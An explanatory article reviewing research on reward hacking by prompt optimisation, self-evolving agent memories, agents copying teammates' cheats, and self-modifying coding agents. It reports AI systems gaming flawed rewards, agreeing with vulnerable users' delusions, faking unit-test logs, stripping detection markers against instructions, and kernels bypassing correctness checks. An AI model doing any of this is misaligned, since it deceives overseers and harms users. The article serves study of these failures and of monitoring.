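People who search for jailbreaks are deliberately trying to make a model give answers that its developers trained it to refuse. Most people who search over prompts have a more ordinary goal, such as a chatbot that makes fewer mistakes, and only an imperfect score to guide them. They usually search over the system prompt, the instructions that a developer places before every conversation.

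Wahi notes that a misleading instruction in a shared system prompt can affect a whole class of later answers, whereas a misleading explanation in a single conversation may spoil just one. In one incident, corrupted labels led the optimisation to remove correct compliance rules.

### How GEPA revises a prompt

*GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) introduced a method for optimising prompts that uses two models. The executor does the task, and the optimiser rewrites the executor's instructions. The weights of both models stay fixed.

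1. The program starts with a pool containing one simple prompt.
2. It picks a prompt from the pool and runs the executor with it on a small batch of training tasks.
3. The optimiser reads the prompt, the executor's answers, their scores and any written feedback, such as a compiler's error messages. It reflects on what went wrong and writes a revised prompt.
4. The executor repeats the batch with the revised prompt. If the average score improves, the program also scores the prompt on a separate set of validation tasks and adds it to the pool.
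5. When the budget runs out, the program returns the prompt with the highest average validation score.

In the second step, the program takes the prompts that score best on at least one validation task, discards any that another prompt dominates, and picks one at random, with probability proportional to the number of tasks on which it is best. If there are no ties, a prompt that leads on 30 of 50 tasks has a 60% chance of being picked, and one that leads on a single task has a 2% chance. Always revising the prompt with the best overall score tends to leave the search stuck. On four tasks with Qwen3 8B, an open model from Alibaba, that rule raised the average score by 6.1 points, compared with 12.4 for GEPA's rule.

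GEPA uses no gradients, but its optimiser gets much more information than a score alone. It can read a failed answer and write an instruction that addresses the failure, so the limit on choosing among N independently written prompts doesn't apply.

This makes the search efficient. On six tasks with Qwen3 8B, GEPA raised the average score from 45.2 to 54.9 using about 3,900 runs of the system per task. GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that changes the weights, reached 48.9 with 24,000 runs. GRPO scored higher only on a set of competition maths problems, 38% to 32%.

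### Three rewards with a known flaw

Biddulph and Carroll used GEPA to study what happens when the reward is wrong. Their executor was Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model with 30 billion weights. The optimisers were GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Opus, leading models of late 2025. Each run allowed 1,000 scored answers, with batches of 10 training tasks and 50 validation tasks. They built three environments, each with a flaw that the executor could exploit without elaborate reasoning.

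In Hinted MMLU, the executor answers multiple-choice questions from many subjects. Half the questions contain a hint that points to a wrong answer. The six kinds of hint include a user's stated opinion, a black square beside one option and a fake piece of grading code. The proxy reward gives credit for following the hint on questions that have one, and for the correct answer on the rest. The true reward always gives credit for the correct answer.

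Targeted Sycophancy simulates users who ask whether a delusional idea is true, such as that someone is tracking them through a switched-off phone. Notes from earlier conversations show whether each user trusts AI uncritically or checks its advice. With sceptical users, the proxy reward is higher for replies that show empathy, offer a realistic explanation and say there is no evidence for the belief, but with trusting users it is higher for replies that agree. The true reward uses the criteria for sceptical users with everyone.

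In Word Chain, the executor links two words through a series of set phrases, then lists as many reasons as it can why each link might be invalid. A language model grades the links after reading the whole reply, so honest self-criticism can lower the executor's score. The true reward averages two scores. One comes from grading the links again with all commentary removed, and the other is 1 if the reply contains a genuine, unhedged criticism of itself and 0 if it doesn't.

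The hacking rate is the share of exploitable test cases in which the executor exploits the flaw. Exploiting it means giving the hinted wrong answer, agreeing with a trusting user's delusion or leaving out unhedged self-criticism. Language models judged the last two. On a sample of 120 decisions, including some about whether a text stated the hack, the judges agreed with two human annotators 88% of the time. The annotators agreed with each other 93% of the time.

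### How far behaviour moved

Optimisation generally increased hacking and lowered the true reward. The table shows the results for the prompt with the highest proxy reward in each environment. For Hinted MMLU, it shows the range across the best prompts for the six kinds of hint.

| Environment | Proxy reward | True reward | Hacking rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinted MMLU | 0.86–0.90 | 0.38–0.40 | 94–100% |
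| Targeted Sycophancy | 0.83 | 0.46 | 92% |
| Word Chain | 0.63 | 0.24 | 92% |

These are the most successful prompts, so they show what the search can achieve rather than what a typical run produces. In Word Chain, the hacking rate averaged 47% in one version of the experiment.

We can estimate how much the hack lowered the true reward in Hinted MMLU. With the black square as the hint, the executor followed every hint, which contributed 0.50 to the proxy reward of 0.89. The other 0.39 came from the questions without hints, so the executor got about 78% of those right. If the hinted questions were equally hard, an executor that ignored every hint would have received a proxy reward of about 0.39 and a true reward of about 0.78. With the optimised prompt, the proxy reward was 0.89 and the true reward was 0.39. The executor's behaviour before the search was somewhere in between, because it already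 followed some hints.

In Targeted Sycophancy, the harm was to the trusting users. The agreement score can't exceed 1, so a proxy reward of 0.83 means replies to sceptical users averaged at least 0.66 on the sensible criteria. Since the overall true reward was 0.46, replies to trusting users averaged at most 0.26 on the same criteria. A developer who tested the chatbot only as a sceptical user would have seen fairly good answers.

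In Word Chain, the grader gave the chains 0.63 when each link came with a confident statement that it was valid, but only about 0.40 without the commentary. The second figure is calculated from the two scores that make up the true reward, which must add up to 0.48. The hacking rate of 92% contributes 0.08, which leaves about 0.40 for the chains themselves.

The drift behind these losses may be modest. Suppose the executor chose each hinted wrong answer 7% of the time before the search and 98% afterwards. The KL divergence, counting only the choice of letter, is then about 2.5 nats, less than the limit of 3.2 for best-of-64. The true figure could be smaller, since the executor already followed some hints, or larger, since it would rarely choose a wrong answer to an easy question. Either way, the search only had to make a nearby behaviour common, which didn't need the enormous density ratios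 of a forced sentence or a crammed vector. Once it had found a prompt that did this, every later answer took a single draw.

This challenges the premise that search on a frozen model stays where the proxy is roughly right. In Hinted MMLU, the proxy was wrong on half of the ordinary questions, so there was no region near the reference distribution where it was reliable. Few real rewards are that bad. The experiment shows that prompt search can exploit a large and common flaw, but it is weaker evidence about rare ones.

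### Whether the search finds the flaw unasked

The optimisers seemed reluctant to propose reward hacks, which Biddulph and Carroll attribute to safety training. In three of the four versions of the experiment, they therefore added a paragraph asking the optimiser for strategies that maximise the reward, whether or not these are hacks. It explained that the environment was simulated and that the results would help to fix the reward. Two of those three versions also showed the optimiser answers from a teacher, a copy of the executor trained on the task by reinforcement learning with the same flawed reward. All the prompts behind the table came from runs with the added paragraph, and most of them also had a teacher.

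The version without these additions better tests what happens when nobody wants a hack. In Hinted MMLU, GEPA found the hack readily, and the added paragraph raised the final proxy reward by only 0.06. In each of the other two environments, only one of the nine runs without the additions produced prompts with a hacking rate above 60%.

Ordinary prompt search can therefore leave a flaw largely unexploited, but the executor's frozen weights explain little of this, because the executor was the same in all four versions. The added paragraph changed only what the optimiser proposed, and the teacher only gave the optimiser better examples to copy. In Word Chain, the teacher raised the final proxy reward by a further 0.18. The plain runs exploited the flaw less because the optimiser tended to avoid the hack and because the hack was hard to find within 1,000 answers. A different optimiser or a larger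 budget could remove either limit without changing the executor.

These comparisons are noisy. Biddulph and Carroll tested nine effects of this kind, and only those of the paragraph in Hinted MMLU and the teacher in Word Chain were statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests. With nine runs per version in two of the environments, they could easily have missed real effects.

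In one case, the executor's training did make it less likely to follow the system prompt. One kind of hint is a fake earlier exchange in which the assistant has already given an answer, followed by the user's request not to anchor on it. To earn the reward, the executor has to repeat that answer despite the request, but it often didn't, even when the system prompt required it to. When Biddulph and Carroll deleted the request, one optimised prompt's average reward rose from 0.69 to 0.87.

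But a better prompt overcame most of this resistance. The best one for this kind of hint describes such requests as attempts to trick the assistant, tells it to ignore them, and warns that changing the answer will earn a score of zero. With that prompt, the hacking rate was 94%. The executor's trained habit of following the user made the hack harder to find but didn't stop the search from finding it.

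### Whether the prompt gives the hack away

The study mainly tested whether a person could spot the hack by reading the prompt, and usually a person could. The best prompt for fake grading code tells the executor to look for validation logic and choose the answer that logic specifies, whatever the facts. *Prompt Optimization Makes Misalignment Legible* (Biddulph, 2026), which describes an earlier version of the study, includes a Targeted Sycophancy prompt that divides users into sceptics and believers and suggests advice for each, such as "Seek therapy" for sceptics and "Use encryption/shielding" for believers.

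For a systematic test, Biddulph and Carroll took the cases in which the executor had hacked and had GPT-5 check whether the system prompt stated the hack. The monitor's recall is the share of these cases in which GPT-5 found the hack. They compared this with recall for models trained by reinforcement learning. What those models learned is stored in their weights, so GPT-5 could read only their chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer. Among models that hacked often, recall was higher for optimised prompts than for chains of thought in all three environments.

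The size of the advantage is less certain. The experiments deliberately use hacks that a model can carry out without writing any reasoning, which are the hardest to catch in a chain of thought. The choice of judge also matters. In Targeted Sycophancy, recall for the trained models that hacked most often was 0.45 with GPT-5 as the judge, and it would be an estimated 0.75 or so with Claude Opus 5, a newer model. The two judges disagreed on 18% of the chains of thought but only 4% of the prompts, because a prompt usually contains an explicit instruction, while reasoning is often ambiguous.

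The optimiser might also have stated hacks openly because the experimenters asked for them. Asking made almost no difference in Hinted MMLU. But in Word Chain, prompts from the only run without the added paragraph that hacked often had a recall of 0.32, compared with 0.93 for prompts from runs with the paragraph at similar hacking rates. Biddulph and Carroll conclude that the paragraph is not the main reason for the prompts' advantage, and 0.32 is still far above the 0.01 for reinforcement learning in that environment. But one run is very little evidence about how openly an optimiser describes hacks that nobody requested, which is when a developer would most need the description.

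The system prompt also won't mention a hack if the executor already does it. In an early version of Word Chain with a milder request for self-criticism, the executor rarely criticised itself whatever the system prompt contained. The optimiser didn't need to add an instruction against self-criticism, so a reviewer would have found no sign of the hack in the prompt. In Hinted MMLU, by contrast, many prompts contained an instruction to hack that the executor didn't reliably follow.

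Some of the text in an optimised prompt has no effect on the reward, which makes the prompt harder to review. Biddulph and Carroll could often cut prompts to less than half their length while keeping at least 95% of the reward and an equally clear description of the hack. One prompt shrank from 742 characters to 208, and its proxy reward fell only from 0.90 to 0.87.

### Deleting the instructions

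If the prompt states the hack, someone can delete those instructions. Biddulph and Carroll gave Gemini 3 Pro a description of the hack in each environment and had it remove the offending instructions. Hacking and the proxy reward fell, while the true reward rose. They also tried a general description of reward hacking, since a developer may not know which hack to look for. That worked about as well in Hinted MMLU and Targeted Sycophancy but did little in Word Chain.

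| Word Chain prompts | True reward | Hacking rate |
|---|---|---|
| After optimisation | 0.39 | 47% |
| Edited, specific description | 0.49 | 25% |
| Edited, general description | 0.41 | 43% |

With the general description, Gemini did not treat an instruction to leave out criticism as a hack. It was given only the system prompt, which didn't show that the user would ask for criticism. With the specific description, the hacking rate was still 25%. The standard errors are large (5 points for the unedited true reward and 10 for the unedited hacking rate), so the exact size of the improvement is uncertain.

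One of the edited Word Chain prompts still contains a second exploit. It advises linking AIRCRAFT to COMPLETION through THE, on the grounds that "the aircraft" and "the completion" are phrases. But the task asks for set phrases, whose meaning people can't fully work out from the separate words. The editor left this advice in because its description covered only the suppression of criticism. The measured true reward may not reflect the problem either, since half of it comes from the same grader the search had learned to satisfy.

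Biddulph and Carroll say that removing the hack preserves legitimate gains. These can be small. In their Hinted MMLU example, the only instruction left after editing concerns the format of the answer. In Targeted Sycophancy, the edited prompt tells the executor to compassionately reject every metaphysical or spiritual idea and recommend professional support. This prompt scores well on the true reward, but they warn that its criteria are a proxy for what people want and that maximising them would not be good in practice.

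A few prompts caused hacking without describing it, mostly after an editor had removed the main instruction. One called the executor a logic engine that interacts with a grading script, which made it copy the script's answer more often. Another recommended jargon such as "Quantum" and "Surveillance", which led the executor to support delusions with pseudoscience. Biddulph and Carroll expect a careful reader to notice that such phrases look odd.

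That would be harder with a prompt from Agrawal and colleagues. They reversed the reward so that GEPA searched for instructions that made GPT-5 Mini fail at competition maths. The instructions could not contradict the task or leave out anything needed to solve it. The search produced an ordinary request with a few added facts, including one about honey never spoiling. Accuracy fell from 76% to 10% on 30 problems from a later year's competition. Most replies ended with the placeholder from the formatting instruction instead of an answer.

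That prompt is easy to read but doesn't describe the failure. It probably differs from the sycophancy prompts because Biddulph and Carroll's optimisers could state a hack openly without penalty, while Agrawal and colleagues excluded prompts that openly undermined the task. If a developer made a reviewer's approval part of the reward, the search might likewise favour prompts that cause hacking but look harmless. Biddulph doesn't expect a method like GEPA to produce completely illegible prompts unless someone trains the optimiser to write them, but the maths example shows that a legible prompt can still conceal its effect. It is safer to read the prompt after the search and test the executor's behaviour separately.

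### The gap between prompting and fine-tuning

In two of the three flawed environments, no prompt matched the proxy reward that Biddulph and Carroll obtained with reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning needed roughly 20 to 160 times as many executor answers as the prompt search, and it had no KL penalty to keep the model near its starting point. A defender of frozen weights could argue that this shortfall is a safety margin, since a method that can't fully maximise a flawed reward can't fully exploit it.

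Trivedi and colleagues analyse this shortfall mathematically. Align-Pro, their method, trains a small language model, the prompter, to rewrite users' prompts for a larger model whose weights stay frozen. Let R(x, x′) be the average reward of the frozen model's answers when the prompter replaces the prompt x with x′. The prompter ρ should maximise

average of R(x, x′) − λ × KL(ρ ‖ ρ₀),

where ρ₀ is the prompter before this training and λ sets the penalty for departing from it. The solution has the same form as the optimal fine-tuned model,

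ρ*(x′ | x) = ρ₀(x′ | x) × e^(R(x, x′)/λ) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to one. Suppose that the original prompter chooses rewrite A 90% of the time, with an average reward of 0.4, and rewrite B 10% of the time, with an average reward of 0.8. With λ = 0.2, the trained prompter chooses B 45% of the time. With λ = 0.05, it chooses B 99.7% of the time.

If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the KL penalty prevents any rewrite from becoming more than e^(1/λ) times as likely as before, just as it limits outputs in fine-tuning. The frozen model receives only the rewrite, not the original question, so the same limit applies to its answers. With λ = 0.2, a behaviour that occurred once in a million answers with the original prompter can occur at most about 148 times in a million. GEPA has no KL penalty, so this limit does not apply to it.

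The gap is the average reward of the optimal fine-tuned model minus that of the frozen model with the trained prompter. Trivedi and colleagues prove that

gap ≤ r_max × (D₁ + D₂) − λ × KL(ρ* ‖ ρ₀),

where r_max is the highest possible reward. D₁ and D₂ are average total variation distances. The total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of answers, so it lies between 0 and 1. D₁ compares the fine-tuned model with the frozen one. D₂ compares the frozen model's answers to the user's own prompt with its answers to the original prompter's rewrites. If r_max = 1, D₁ = 0.3, D₂ = 0.1, λ = 0.2 and the KL divergence is 0.5 nats, prompting earns at most 0.3 less than fine-tuning.

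This theorem can't serve as a safety margin, because it only limits how far prompting's reward can fall below fine-tuning's. This limit applies to any reward, including a flawed one. If fine-tuning could exploit a flaw with only a small change in the model's answers, D₁ would be small, and prompting would have to score nearly as high on the flawed reward. A safety margin would require a proof that the gap is at least some size, which Trivedi and colleagues leave to future work. The gap can even be negative, since the fine-tuned model in the comparison has its own KL penalty. In practice, GEPA outscored GRPO on five of Agrawal and colleagues' six tasks.

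This kind of search can improve a frozen model's answers when the reward is reasonable. Trivedi and colleagues trained their prompters on scores from a general reward model. GPT-4 then preferred the answers to rewritten prompts over the frozen model's ordinary answers in 11 of 12 combinations of models and datasets, and the other was a tie. Each comparison used only 100 samples and GPT-4 is an imperfect judge, but the prompters had not been trained on its judgements.

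When prompting raises a flawed reward less than fine-tuning does, it may not reduce harm and benefit equally. Suppose fine-tuning raises a proxy by 0.5, of which 0.3 comes from a hack and 0.2 from real skill. A prompt that raises it by 0.3 might capture the whole hack and none of the skill. This is plausible when the hack is easy to describe, because the executor can already agree with someone, copy an answer or leave out a criticism. One sentence can be enough to make it do so, but there may be no short instruction that conveys a skill it lacks. With the best prompt, the executor hacked in at least 92% of cases in all three environments, including the two where reinforcement learning achieved a higher reward.

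The gap would protect more against hacks that require new abilities. Biddulph and Carroll tested only simple hacks on one executor, so their results don't show how prompt search would handle, say, a software exploit that the executor can't write unaided. They also note that a single prompt can hold only so much information, and suggest that automatically optimising the program around the model could ease this limit, because the program can supply different prompts in different situations.

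## Agents that rewrite their own memory and code

An AI agent is a language model inside a program that lets it act, such as by running code or using a web browser, and feeds the results back to it. Many agents also keep notes on past tasks and read them before starting new ones. An agent with this kind of memory keeps changing its own input for as long as people use it, whereas a prompt search such as GEPA stops when its budget runs out and returns one prompt, which a developer can read and test.

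Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, describe the usual loop:

1. The agent attempts a task and gets feedback, such as whether it succeeded.
2. It condenses the attempt and the feedback into a short lesson and adds this to its memory, M.
3. When a new task x arrives, it retrieves the lessons most relevant to x, written M(x).
4. The model answers the task with those lessons in its input.

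An output y therefore has probability π(y | x, M(x)). As in a search over prompts, freezing the weights fixes π but not M. The feedback acts as a reward when it determines which lessons the agent keeps or trusts. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) calls an agent self-evolving only if such a signal guides the changes, the changes outlast the session, and the agent makes them without a person approving each one.

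### Coding practice and refusals

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) call harmful drift in such agents "misevolution" in *Your Agent May Misevolve*. In one experiment, they ran a coding agent on Qwen3-Coder-480B, a model with 480 billion weights. The agent practised on 50 real software problems for three rounds and distilled strategies from its attempts. This raised the share of problems it solved from 46% to 60%.

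Shao and colleagues then gave the model 160 requests for malicious code, with and without the stored strategies in its input. The refusal rate fell from 99.4% without the strategies to 54.4% with them, and the attack success rate rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. The other quarter of the answers given with the strategies were neither refusals nor successful attacks. Most of these were probably irrelevant or unfinished code, for which the grader, GPT-4o, had intermediate scores.

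The number of requests the model did not refuse rose from 1 to 73. Best-of-N would need at least 73 ordinary samples per request to produce that increase, whatever reward it used, while the agent needed only one answer per request.

It is less clear that the lessons themselves caused the drop in refusals. Before the practice, the model's standing instructions were a single sentence calling it a helpful coding assistant. Afterwards, they also suggested learning from earlier successes, and a block of strategies and notes followed, with the malicious request at the end. A long coding context might weaken refusals whatever it contains, and Shao and colleagues did not test one of equal length without the lessons. They found a similar drop, from 46.3% to 11.9%, with a smaller model (Qwen2.5-72B) and another memory system, but again reported no such test.

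Part of the effect comes from how the memory is presented to the model. When Shao and colleagues told the larger model to treat its memories as reference material and decide independently, its refusal rate recovered to 66.9% and the attack success rate fell to 13.1%. The agent still solved 60% of the software problems.

### Repeating what scored well

Shao and colleagues also tested whether agents would repeat actions that had earned high ratings even when doing so was bad for the user or the business. They wrote 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each case paired a memory of three successful and three failed interactions with a new request. In one case, the memory linked refunds to satisfied customers, and the agent issued a refund when asked about the exchange policy. In another, Gemini 2.5 Pro offered reassurance and breathing exercises to a user who had been shot.

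Without a memory, none of the seven models made an unsafe choice. With a memory, the number of unsafe choices in a single run ranged from 14 out of 40 for GPT-5 to 39 out of 40 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-5's rate was therefore 35%, although Shao and colleagues write that leading models, including GPT-5, made unsafe choices in more than 60% of cases. Human judges' totals differed from the automatic grader's by at most two cases per model, so grading errors can't explain the result.

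The hand-built memories are a bigger limitation. The customer-service prompt defined success as a satisfaction score of 90 or more and listed how often each action had achieved it. The experiment shows that models often follow a misleading record when given one, but not how often agents would build such a record themselves.

Shao and colleagues ran a simulation in which an agent using Qwen2.5-72B started with an empty memory and handled 100 rounds of simulated customer requests. They tested it on ten fixed queries every ten rounds. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, when safety collapsed. According to the logs, the agent had recently granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, after which it associated refunds with good ratings. A single lucky outcome can therefore be enough to start the drift, although ten queries are few and another run might go differently. The simulated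 customer's ratings may also have been biased by design, because the rating instructions printed in the appendix, which seem to come from a sales scenario, reserve high scores for a representative who lies about the product.

### Learning only from harmless tasks

Zhao and colleagues removed two of these confounds. Their agents built their own memories only from harmless tasks, such as navigating websites and doing simulated household chores. The researchers then tested the agents on harmful requests and added the missing control, in which they replaced the lessons with an expanded description of the agent's job that was just as long.

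The table gives attack success rates for agents that kept updating their memories as they worked. The browser tests use requests for harmful actions on websites, and the household tests use requests for dangerous physical actions.

| Model | Browser, no memory | Browser, memory | Browser, longer instructions | Household, no memory | Household, memory | Household, longer instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
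| GPT-4o | 37% | 51% | 38% | 21.2% | 27.9% | 23.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17% | 22% | 17% | 30.1% | 36.8% | 26.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48% | 64% | 49% | 24.5% | 32.3% | 24.5% |
| Qwen3-235B | 39% | 51% | 41% | 25.3% | 27.9% | 22.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65% | 79% | 68% | 15.6% | 24.5% | 16.0% |

Longer instructions raised attack success by at most three points, so length alone doesn't explain the memory's effect in these agents. This makes length a less likely explanation for the drop in Qwen3-Coder-480B's refusals, but doesn't rule it out, because that model's context was different.

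In a separate test with memories fixed in advance, attack success rose in all 21 combinations of seven models and three benchmarks, by 1.8 to 14 points. Some of the smaller increases could be chance, but a rise in every combination is hard to explain by chance. GPT-4o graded the answers. If it was consistently too strict or too lenient, that would distort the results both with and without memory, so such a bias is unlikely to have caused the difference.

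These memories contained accurate, harmless lessons on how to complete tasks. The practice tasks never called for a refusal, so none of the lessons showed when to refuse. Agents became less safe when they retrieved more lessons at a time. Their safety showed no sign of recovery and continued to decline in runs of more than 800 steps.

Part of the increase came from greater competence rather than weaker caution. Zhao and colleagues read the cases in which the memory had turned a safe response into an unsafe one. On the household tests, between 18% and 39% of these cases, depending on the model, arose mainly because the memory helped the agent write its commands in the right format. Without the memory, the agent had been safe partly because it made formatting errors.

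When the practice tasks included harmful ones and the agent stored lessons about refusing them, attacks succeeded less often, but the agent also began to refuse harmless requests. Selecting lessons more carefully can therefore reduce the drift, but it makes the agent somewhat less useful.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

Agents that work in teams often read each other's work. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied this in 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. The agents' weights were fixed, so only the context could change what they did.

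The agents solved programming problems in which one of the visible tests expected a wrong answer, so every correct program failed that test. The instructions told agents not to write code that singled out particular test inputs, and to stop and report the problem if they couldn't complete the task as specified. An agent cheated if it passed the faulty test anyway, for instance by returning the expected wrong answer for that input. In most of the team experiments, agents could open a shared record of teammates' code, where a program had labelled each submission "accepted" if it passed the visible tests.

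Among agents working alone, 7% cheated. In live teams, 94% of agents cheated after seeing an accepted cheat, compared with 4% of those whose record contained only honest work. This comparison may exaggerate the effect, because agents cheat more on some problems than others, and those problems will have both more cheats in the record and more cheating afterwards. The table comes from a better-controlled experiment, in which Vaid set the number of accepted cheats in the record.

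| Accepted cheats in the record | GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5.6 Terra |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 9% | 17% |
| One | 96% | 86% | 58% |
| Three | 100% | 94% | 68% |

An accepted cheat gives other agents both a working method and a sign that cheating is allowed, and both seem to affect whether they cheat. When Vaid added a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater, copying fell from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, a reviewer model rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents that then saw these cheats in the record cheated too.

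Even telling agents how the system accepts code could start the cheating. With an empty record, 30 of 68 lone agents cheated after reading that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. When Vaid left that sentence out, only 4 of 68 agents in teams cheated.

Vaid also placed one permanent cheater in networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the latest code from six neighbours, without labels. On the first problem, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds, but the share reached only 12% when honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test. In a separate team experiment, 82% of agents cheated after a warning if a cheat was already labelled as accepted in the record, compared with 20% if the cheat had no label.

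Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated. When its context included an accepted cheat, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. The other models were given the same context, so a model's training can determine whether a bad example changes its behaviour. But Vaid tested only one Anthropic model, and notes that Hu and colleagues found that an earlier one, Claude Opus 4.7, copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5.

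The main limitation is the task, because all honest work failed the visible tests. The results show how quickly agents can spread a way around such a test, but honest work can pass most everyday checks. Vaid also planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. The grading is a minor concern, since a program flagged suspicious code, and language models that didn't know the experimental condition then read every flagged submission and a tenth of the others.

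### Clearing the memory

Deleting an agent's memory restores its original input, and therefore its original distribution of outputs, if the weights, the standing instructions and the surrounding program have stayed the same. This is an advantage of frozen weights. A developer who saved the old weights can also undo a weight change by loading them again, although Lin and colleagues say that changes to weights, unlike changes to text, cannot be precisely undone. With a memory, however, someone can read it and delete one bad lesson while keeping the rest, which is rarely possible with weights.

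Removing a model's memory to restore its original behaviour doesn't make that behaviour safe. In *MemEvoBench*, Xie, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave models memories that mixed sound and misleading advice, then asked three rounds of related questions and added each answer to the memory. They also ran the same questions without any memory. The advice questions covered subjects such as health and money, while the tool tasks involved software such as email and used memories containing examples of careless work. The table gives the share of unsafe responses in the first and third rounds.

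| Task and model | Round 1, memory | Round 1, none | Round 3, memory | Round 3, none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 67.0% | 27.3% | 55.0% | 21.2% |
| Advice, Qwen3-32B | 85.2% | 50.5% | 89.8% | 66.7% |
| Tools, Qwen3-32B | 77.1% | 78.3% | 89.2% | 89.2% |
| Tools, Qwen3-Next-80B | 78.3% | 77.1% | 84.3% | 88.0% |

Removing the memory prevented many of the unsafe answers on advice questions but made almost no difference on tool tasks, so most of the tool-task failures can't have come from the memory. Xie and colleagues conclude that the risk comes from biased memory rather than the models' lack of knowledge, but their results support this only for the advice questions.

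On tool tasks, Qwen3-32B's unsafe rate rose by about 11 points between rounds even without memory, which suggests that the later tasks were harder. Comparing conditions within a round is therefore safer. In the third round of advice questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro's unsafe rate was 80% when simulated users praised risky shortcuts and criticised caution, compared with 55% without such feedback.

These memories were also artificial, written by Claude Opus 4.5 and reviewed by people. GPT-5.2 graded the responses. Xie and colleagues report that it was 96.2% accurate on 50 hand-labelled responses, which can't be quite right, because 48 out of 50 is 96% and 49 is 98%. An error rate of about 4% would still be far too small to explain the gap on advice questions.

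Vaid's experiments with a second problem come closest to testing the effect of clearing an agent's context after it has drifted. When the same conversation continued with an empty record, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat on the first problem cheated on the new one, compared with 32% of those that hadn't. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%, a difference that could be due to chance. Clearing the shared record was not enough when the conversation continued, but starting again from notes removed most of the effect. Some cheating remained because about a third of agents cheated even without having seen an example.

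A new session also doesn't clear what an agent has saved elsewhere. Lin and colleagues tried 40 attacks on Hermes, an open-source framework for self-evolving agents, and all 40 left a lasting change. A full reset has to clear stored notes, tools the agent has written and any copies other agents have kept. It also discards what the agent has learned, so the coding agent on Qwen3-Coder-480B would go back from solving 60% of problems to 46%.

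### Rewriting the program around the model

The program around a model controls what the model reads, how often it runs and what happens to its answers. Shao and colleagues tested AFlow, a method that searches over such programs while the model stays fixed. AFlow started with a program that asked Qwen2.5-72B for a single answer, and revised it over 20 rounds to raise its score on coding problems. Accuracy rose from 81.6% to 93.3%. On requests for malicious code, refusals fell from 36.3% to 5.6% and attack success rose from 54.4% to 83.1%.

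The winning program looks harmless. It asks the model for three separate answers and then has it choose the best, and the model tended to choose detailed code over a refusal or a mock-up. If each answer independently had a 36.3% chance of being a refusal, all three would be refusals only 4.8% of the time, so choosing a non-refusal whenever there was one could explain the whole drop in refusals. In practice, a model tends to refuse the same requests each time, so all three answers would be refusals more often than that, and other parts of the new program may have contributed to the drop. Either way, a step that improves ordinary coding can weaken safety without any instruction to do so.

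*The Darwin Gödel Machine*, by the Japanese company Sakana AI and researchers at the University of British Columbia, describes a more ambitious search. A coding agent edits its own Python code, including its tools and the steps it follows. It tests each new version on programming problems and keeps an archive of versions from which later ones can branch. Its score on SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems, rose from 20% to 50%. Versions developed with one language model also improved the results of other models, so the gains came from changes to the code, not the weights.

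The Darwin Gödel Machine sometimes pretended to use its tools. In one case, it wrote a fake log of its unit tests running and passing. The log entered the agent's own context, much like a misleading memory, and in later steps the agent treated the untested code as correct.

Sakana AI then ran a separate search with the goal of reducing invented tool calls. According to *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025), the scoring program added markers to the log whenever a tool really ran. If the same markers appeared in the model's own text, the model had imitated a tool call. Some versions of the agent actually invented fewer tool calls. Another got a perfect score by removing the markers, against explicit instructions, so that the scoring program had nothing to detect. The researchers found this by reading the archive, which records every change to the code.

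The researchers had hidden the scoring functions from the agent while it edited itself. This kind of hacking happened anyway, though they found it was more frequent when the functions were visible. The argument from frozen weights doesn't cover this exploit, because the evolved code altered the text after the model had produced it.

*The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier Sakana project that used language models to search for faster CUDA kernels, small programs that carry out calculations such as matrix multiplication on Nvidia graphics processors. The system tested each kernel for correctness and speed, then showed the models up to five correct ones, ordered from slowest to fastest, and asked for better versions. The researchers reported improvements on 186 of 250 tasks, with a median speedup of 1.52 times on those tasks and more than 50 times for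 some operations. They also published over 17,000 kernels, which they described as verified.

Some of the fastest kernels did not do the required computation. The newsletter Import AI (2025) reports that a Twitter user found the flaw by examining the published kernels. Sakana then acknowledged, in a statement quoted in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025), that the system had found a "memory exploit in the evaluation code" that let some kernels avoid the correctness check.

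The tasks came from KernelBench, a public benchmark. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) explains how such an exploit can work there. The benchmark ran the trusted reference program before the new kernel, so the new kernel could pick up the reference program's results. Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* lists a simple version among the common hacks, in which the kernel does no computation and reuses the same region of memory. If the correct answer is still there, the kernel passes the check and appears extremely fast.

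The search rewarded speed among kernels that passed the check, and a kernel that skips the calculation is faster than any that does it. The search could therefore find a flaw in the check without being directed to look for one. Once such a kernel had passed, the system could show it to the models as an example for the next round.

In a follow-up paper, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, Lange, Sun and colleagues (2025) ran a revised system on 200 KernelBench tasks and found more exploits, with false speedups of 50 to 120 times. When they excluded the tasks with known flaws, the average speedup fell from 3.13 to 1.49 times. Not all of that drop was due to cheating, because some of the excluded tasks had unnecessarily slow reference programs.

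They then built a new benchmark that tests each kernel on varied inputs, and added language models to check the code for errors before it runs. Each checker was tested on a balanced set of 30 kernels and classified between 73% and 82% of them correctly, so the checkers can filter candidates but can't replace the tests. On the new benchmark, the best kernels ran the basic calculation up to 2.5 times as fast as the standard software.
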